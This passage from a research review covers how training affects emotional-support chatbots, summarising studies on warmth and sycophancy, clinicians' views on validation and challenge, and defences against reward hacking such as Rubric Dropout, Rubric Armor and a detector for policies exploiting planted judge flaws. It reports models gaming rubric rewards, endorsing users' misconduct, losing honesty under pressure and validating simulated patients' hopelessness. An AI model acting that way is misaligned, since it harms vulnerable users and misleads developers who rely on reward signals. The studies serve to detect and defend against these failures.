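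Shi and colleagues' own results also suggest that warmth does some harm. They built a smaller training set that resembled the test questions, which avoided most of the damage to factual accuracy. But when the replies in this set were uniformly warm, all three models became less honest on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Llama's score fell from 50 to 27 percent. When the tone of the replies suited each type of question, Llama's score fell only to 42 percent, and Qwen's rose. Their sycophancy test provides little evidence either way, because the models already gave the sycophantic answer more than 93 percent of the time before this training.

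Both studies relied mainly on fine-tuning, but Shi and colleagues also did one reinforcement learning run with PERM's empathy reward. The model's empathy score on counselling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, while its scores on TriviaQA and MASK each fell by about 6 points. Shi and colleagues did not do a comparison run with a neutral reward, so the empathy reward may not have caused these changes.

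In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the models trained without approval-seekers also learned to make clients feel better, yet they endorsed at-fault authors no more than before. So training for emotional support doesn't have to make a model endorse bad behaviour, at least if no large group of clients rewards it for doing so. Unlike the *Nature* study, the experiment didn't measure factual accuracy, so its results don't show whether this training affects it.

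### What clinicians said about agreement and challenge

A model that endorses users less often still has to decide when to disagree. In *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?*, Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 22 mental health experts about ruptures, which are moments of strain in the relationship between therapist and client. A client might withdraw into one-word answers or complain that the sessions aren't helping. The researchers wrote 21 short conversations between a client and a chatbot, each containing ruptures. Each expert read seven of them, described how they would respond, and rated replies by ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

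The experts disagreed about whether a chatbot should side with the client. One thought that it helped when the client needed validation, while another objected that it "doesn't challenge thinking". Several said that agreement could help at first, but became a problem if the chatbot kept agreeing and the conversation made no progress. One expert warned that an agreeable chatbot could confirm the delusions of someone with psychosis.

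Too much challenge can also damage the relationship, and experts criticised some of the chatbots' replies as pushy. One expert described a middle course, which was to let a client stop discussing a difficult subject for the day but make sure it can come up again later.

Validation was among the most common responses from both experts and models. Experts typically used it to lead into further questions, explanation or joint planning. The models often stopped at validation or moved to solutions too soon, and sometimes validated feelings that the client hadn't expressed. The experts rated the models' replies 2.99 out of 5 on average and tended to see them as a reasonable first step rather than a complete repair.

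The models were much better at naming the problem, choosing the intended category of rupture in every conversation. The experts did so 73 percent of the time, partly because they saw several plausible readings. As in the Reddit experiment, recognising a situation didn't guarantee a good response. But Lee and colleagues used invented conversations, and no client reacted to any of the replies, so the study can't show whether the experts' approach would have worked better.

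A model can follow the experts' advice about timing without endorsing anyone, even at first. Under Zhang and colleagues' labels, a reply that only acknowledges the hurt of finding out from photos counts as neither endorsing nor challenging. The model could begin with such a reply and ask about the group chat a few messages later, when the person may be readier to think about what the friend felt on reading it. If the person asks outright whether it was wrong, as in the second message about the party, putting off the answer is much harder to defend.

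## Countermeasures in training and tests outside the reward

Developers have tried to make rubrics harder to exploit and to catch exploitation during training. Most of the measured results come from medicine, science and general requests, so the value of these methods for emotional support is still partly a guess.

### Hiding part of the rubric

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. If opening an answer with a tidy summary satisfies "well organised", it will do so for every message. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves a random share of the criteria out of the reward at each step, always keeping at least three. It scores all replies in a GRPO group on the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable.

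The table applies this to the invented counselling rubric for the message about the party, hiding one of its four criteria at a time.

| Hidden criterion | Endorses the belief | Tests the belief | Stays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7/8 | 6/8 | 8/8 |
| Names the feeling | 4/5 | 3/5 | 5/5 |
| Reflects | 5/6 | 6/6 | 6/6 |
| Asks an open question | 5/6 | 4/6 | 6/6 |
| Avoids endorsing the belief | 7/7 | 5/7 | 7/7 |

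The endorsing reply loses its lead over the testing one only when the criterion for reflecting is hidden. Dropout makes the reward noisier, especially for replies whose lead depends on a single heavily weighted criterion, but it doesn't change which criteria count most on average over many steps. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that this noise makes the model learn shortcuts more slowly, but they present the idea as an intuition rather than an established mechanism.

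The safe reply gets full marks in every row, so dropout can't make up for a missing criterion. Dropout can also hide the only criterion against endorsement, so a developer might want to exempt such criteria from dropout.

In the experiments, GPT-4o-mini scored the training answers to medical and science questions. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge also scored answers to questions from other benchmarks. The table gives averages for the largest model late in training. False credit is the share of criteria that the training judge accepted and the stronger judge rejected.

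| Criteria hidden | Medicine: stronger judge's score | Medicine: false credit | Science: stronger judge's score | Science: false credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 40.4% | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 38.9% | 56.8 | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 37.2% | 57.4 | 29.5% |

In medicine, hiding 60 percent of the criteria gave slightly worse results than hiding none. Each setting had only one run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

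Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the best score. Without dropout, the score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2 in medicine and 67.5 in science, above the late averages of every model in the table. Stopping at the peak would have worked better than continuing to train with dropout, but finding the peak requires the stronger judge, which costs about 20 times as much to run.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If a rubric includes both "names the hurt" and "acknowledges the person's feelings", hiding each at random half the time will hide both only a quarter of the time. Hiding similar criteria together improved the stronger judge's scores further. This could matter for empathy rubrics, which often ask for warmth, validation and acknowledgement in slightly different words.

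### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for missing or vague criteria in a rubric before training begins. A language model writes a reply designed to satisfy every criterion while doing the task badly. If the reply gets full marks and a separate judge confirms a serious defect, another model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad reply now loses points and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

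For the party rubric, the attacking model might submit the safe reply as the answer to the person's tenth message. The repair might then add "helps the person examine the conclusion" to the rubric. This would work only if the judge marked the tenth safe reply as a defect, and a judge that favours warm replies might not.

The repaired rubrics picked the better reply in 77.1 percent of test pairs, compared with 74.0 percent for the best competing method and 70.1 percent for rubrics written in one attempt. When the attacking model described possible defects instead of writing a bad reply, accuracy was 71.7 percent.

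Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three small models on 2,000 general requests. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though often by a small margin. The smallest model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 24.3 percent with the repaired rubrics and 22.8 percent with the best competing rubrics. The gains remained after correction for length and style, which is indirect evidence of less reward hacking.

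### Detecting exploitation from training logs

Wang, Hao and colleagues planted flaws in a judge and built a detector that tries to find when a policy starts to exploit them. The detector is a language model with analysis tools. It has access to the messages, replies, rubrics and total scores, but isn't told which flaw the researchers planted. It compares early replies with late ones, looks for a habit that has become more common, and narrows down when the increase began.

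The best version of the detector found the exploitation in all six test runs and dated its start to within 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six, probably because a stock phrase looks harmless until it appears everywhere. The detector doesn't repair the reward, and the main test didn't measure how often it raises false alarms, because every run in that test was one in which the policy had learned to exploit a planted flaw.

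### What developers have tried on support dialogue

The experiments on dropout, rubric repair and detection did not cover emotional support. Developers of emotional-support models have tried other remedies, such as Dynalize's evolving penalties, rewards for changing tactics between replies, and the reference replies and process scores in Echo-N1.

Developers could also add more prohibitions to a rubric, such as one against presenting a guess about the friend's motives as fact. RIFL, an instruction-following method from Yang, Guo and colleagues, adds a fixed set of criteria against known failures. Dynalize is the closest test in counselling, but it subtracted its penalties from a learned reward. No one seems to have trained a model on the same counselling rubric with and without prohibitions.

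Simulated clients could reward challenge too. A client might gain points when a reply raises the friend's side of the story, or lose points for praise that the client later regrets. No one seems to have tested this directly either, and existing evidence suggests it would be difficult. RLVER's policy mostly learned praise and empathy, although half of its clients hoped for something else. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, training without approval-seekers left endorsement of people at fault roughly unchanged. A policy that rarely challenges anyone gives such clients little to reward, so developers may first have to fine-tune it on examples of good challenges.

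### Checking with another judge

The cheapest test outside the reward is a reference judge, but a developer needs to know how closely it agrees with clinicians. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected 13 studies that reported correlations between judge models and experts, which ranged from 0.40 to 0.94 with a median of 0.69. Agreement on open-ended counselling was among the weakest. In one study of counselling replies, GPT-4o's safety ratings correlated with the experts' at only 0.48. Even a high correlation shows only that a judge ranks replies much as experts do, because a judge that rates every reply two points too high can still have a perfect correlation.

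Judge models seem to do better on narrowly defined qualities. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two judge models rated how much replies soothed, reframed or endorsed. Their chance-corrected agreement with the average of two clinically trained raters ranged from 0.63 to 0.72, and was 0.63 and 0.65 for endorsement.

*Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) found an average intraclass correlation of 0.74 between a judge model's ratings and those of trained psychology students. Agreement was 0.75 on whether a reply interpreted the client's experience but only 0.60 on emotional reactions, where the students also agreed least with one another. An empathy reward may therefore be least reliable when it scores warmth. Clinicians might agree with the judge more or less than the students did.

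A judge can also agree closely with experts overall and still miss one kind of failure. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested whether models gave in to patients' demands in simulated emergency care. Two physicians and a panel of three judge models agreed almost perfectly on whether the model gave in, at 0.94 and 0.96 after correction for chance. But the physicians labeled 5 and 11 percent of the 95 conversations as avoiding the issue, a label the panel never used. A similar panel might miss a support model dodging the question "Was that wrong?"

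Developers can also test qualities that the reward left out. *TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six general-purpose models and six specialised mental health models in eight areas, including crisis handling, privacy and resistance to sycophancy. The specialised models did reasonably well in conversation but had clear weaknesses in knowledge, risk and professional boundaries. None of the twelve models did well in every area.

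### Clinicians and simulated patients

Clinicians' ratings are stronger evidence but expensive. Beikzadeh and colleagues paid clinicians $300 an hour. They also compared each clinician with the majority of the others, which gives a realistic standard for the judge model because clinicians often disagree.

Ratings of separate skills can reveal weaknesses that an overall score would hide. Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, reports that chatbots rated on a scale for human therapists showed strong empathy but struggled to adapt CBT techniques to the individual. But a clinician who reads a transcript can't see what happens to the client afterwards.

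Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) also simulated this in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*. They created 15 patients with alcohol use disorder who differed in severity and readiness to change. A language model played each patient through up to four weekly sessions and updated ten ratings, such as hopelessness and craving, after every reply. Between sessions, it wrote about the patient's week and decided whether the patient had relapsed, left treatment or come to other harm.

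The researchers tested four chatbots, a standard booklet about drinking, and a deliberately harmful chatbot as a check. Each was paired with patients 30 times. The table leaves out the harmful chatbot, whose patients all left treatment after one session.

| Treatment | Adverse outcomes | Suicides |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with a minimal prompt | 217 | 3 |
| Gemini with a motivational interviewing prompt | 262 | 1 |
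| Character.AI's "Psychologist" | 268 | 4 |
| ChatGPT with a motivational interviewing prompt | 362 | 1 |
| Booklet | 489 | 4 |

Telling ChatGPT to use an established counselling method increased adverse outcomes by two thirds, but also made it assess risk more often. The differences in suicides were not statistically significant.

The sessions also show how validation can do harm. Some chatbots accepted a patient's bleak metaphors and kept elaborating on them. One simulated patient privately reasoned, "This feels validating, but confirms my hopelessness". A reward based only on whether the patient felt validated could have favoured that conversation.

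Nine people, six of them professionals, rated 30 of the simulated sessions at 3.77 out of 5 for realism. They found the patients' reactions to bad therapy convincing, but some of the dialogue theatrical. Their ratings don't test whether simulated relapses predict real ones. The booklet's result is a reason for doubt, because reading a standard booklet seems unlikely to do so much more harm than any of the four chatbots. The simulated patients may react badly to the booklet because it can't answer them.

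Dropout can also distort such comparisons. Fewer self-harm crises were recorded with the harmful chatbot than with the others, probably because its patients left before a crisis could occur. Only 369 of the 720 planned sessions took place.

### Trials that measure symptoms

The best evidence comes from randomised trials with real people. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) studied 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, for four weeks, and the rest joined a waiting list.

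| Symptoms | Effect size after four and eight weeks (Cohen's *d*) |
|---|---|
| Depression | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Anxiety | 0.79 to 0.84 |
| Eating disorders | 0.63 to 0.82 |

An effect size of 0.85 means Therabot's users improved by 0.85 standard deviations more than people on the waiting list, a large difference. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) gives an average reduction of 51 percent in depression symptoms. That figure compares users with themselves before treatment, so it includes any improvement that would have happened without treatment. Comparing users with a waiting list also can't separate the effect of Therabot's method from the effects of attention and hope.

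Therabot's developers fine-tuned it on therapy dialogues written by experts, according to *Mental Health AI Chatbot Rivals Human* (2025). The trial therefore supports learning from good examples but provides no evidence about reinforcement learning on an empathy score.

Later results are mixed. ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* describes a trial with 995 distressed university students. After 12 weeks, a conversational agent reduced anxiety by 2.17 points more than group therapy and 2.15 points more than a waiting list. Group therapy therefore did no better than waiting, which makes it a weak comparison. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports another trial, in which access to a generative chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression in new and expectant mothers over a full year.

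*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combined earlier trials of CBT chatbots. It found a moderate reduction in depression (0.40 standard deviations, from ten studies) and almost none in anxiety (0.03, from eight).

No one seems to have published a randomised trial that compares a support model before and after reinforcement learning, with symptoms as the outcome. Such a trial would need to be large, because both groups would receive a capable chatbot. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, researchers would need about 390 people in each group, or about 1,570 for a difference of 0.1.

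### Training for long-term well-being

If the goal is later well-being, developers could try to train for it directly. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* that companies should offer at least one optional mode that does so. They give the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a fine answer once, but repeating it for weeks can keep the person from facing the situation. A reward that scores each reply separately never penalises this repetition.

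They describe several signals that developers could use, at very different costs.

| Signal | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Features of a single reply | Gives support without endorsing the person's conduct | Researchers must first show that the feature predicts well-being |
| A model that predicts the outcome | Estimates partway through whether the person will later feel regret | It needs real outcomes to learn from |
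| Comparison of whole conversations | Prefers the conversation that left less regret | People must report back days or weeks later |

Delay is the first obstacle, because an answer on a follow-up form doesn't show which reply helped. A predictive model can spread the credit through a technique called potential-based shaping. Let Φ<sub>t</sub> be the predicted outcome after reply *t*, and *Y* the outcome that the person reports a month later. Each reply earns the change in the prediction, and the last of the *T* replies earns the difference between *Y* and the previous prediction. The rewards then add up to:

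$$(\Phi_1-\Phi_0)+(\Phi_2-\Phi_1)+\dots+(Y-\Phi_{T-1})=Y-\Phi_0$$

The predictions made during the conversation cancel out, so the policy can't raise its total reward by inflating them. If the developer skips the follow-up and uses the final prediction instead of *Y*, that protection disappears and the predictor becomes another proxy. MICA's reward also lacks this protection, because it relies on a judge model's estimate of the client's remaining needs.

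It is harder to tell whether the conversation caused the outcome. The person who missed the party may feel better a month later because the friend called to apologise. Such luck averages out over many people, but a trial needs so many that a policy would probably learn slowly from this outcome. The outcome may also leave out other people's interests. A conversation that makes the person feel better by ending the friendship may hurt the friend, whose well-being isn't measured. Anderson and colleagues therefore want limits on harm to others as well as a measure of the user's well-being.

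Follow-ups also require the company to link a private conversation to the same person weeks later. Anderson and colleagues propose collecting as little data as possible, and only from people who agree. They argue that companies already train on engagement and similar signals, which can affect people's lives without anyone checking the results. But people who volunteer may differ from those who don't, and if people the model has harmed are more likely to stop answering, the data will make the model look better than it is.

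Some critics would object that training for well-being lets a company decide what is good for people. Anderson and colleagues would let users choose whether the assistant carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them as a coach would. The assistant would have to briefly explain any disagreement, and the user could overrule it. They concede that default settings and labels could still steer users' choices.

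The people who most need to be challenged may be the least likely to ask for it. Zhang and colleagues' models nearly always endorsed people who said they wanted approval. An optional coach would do little for someone who has just called a friend a fake and chooses the supportive mode instead.
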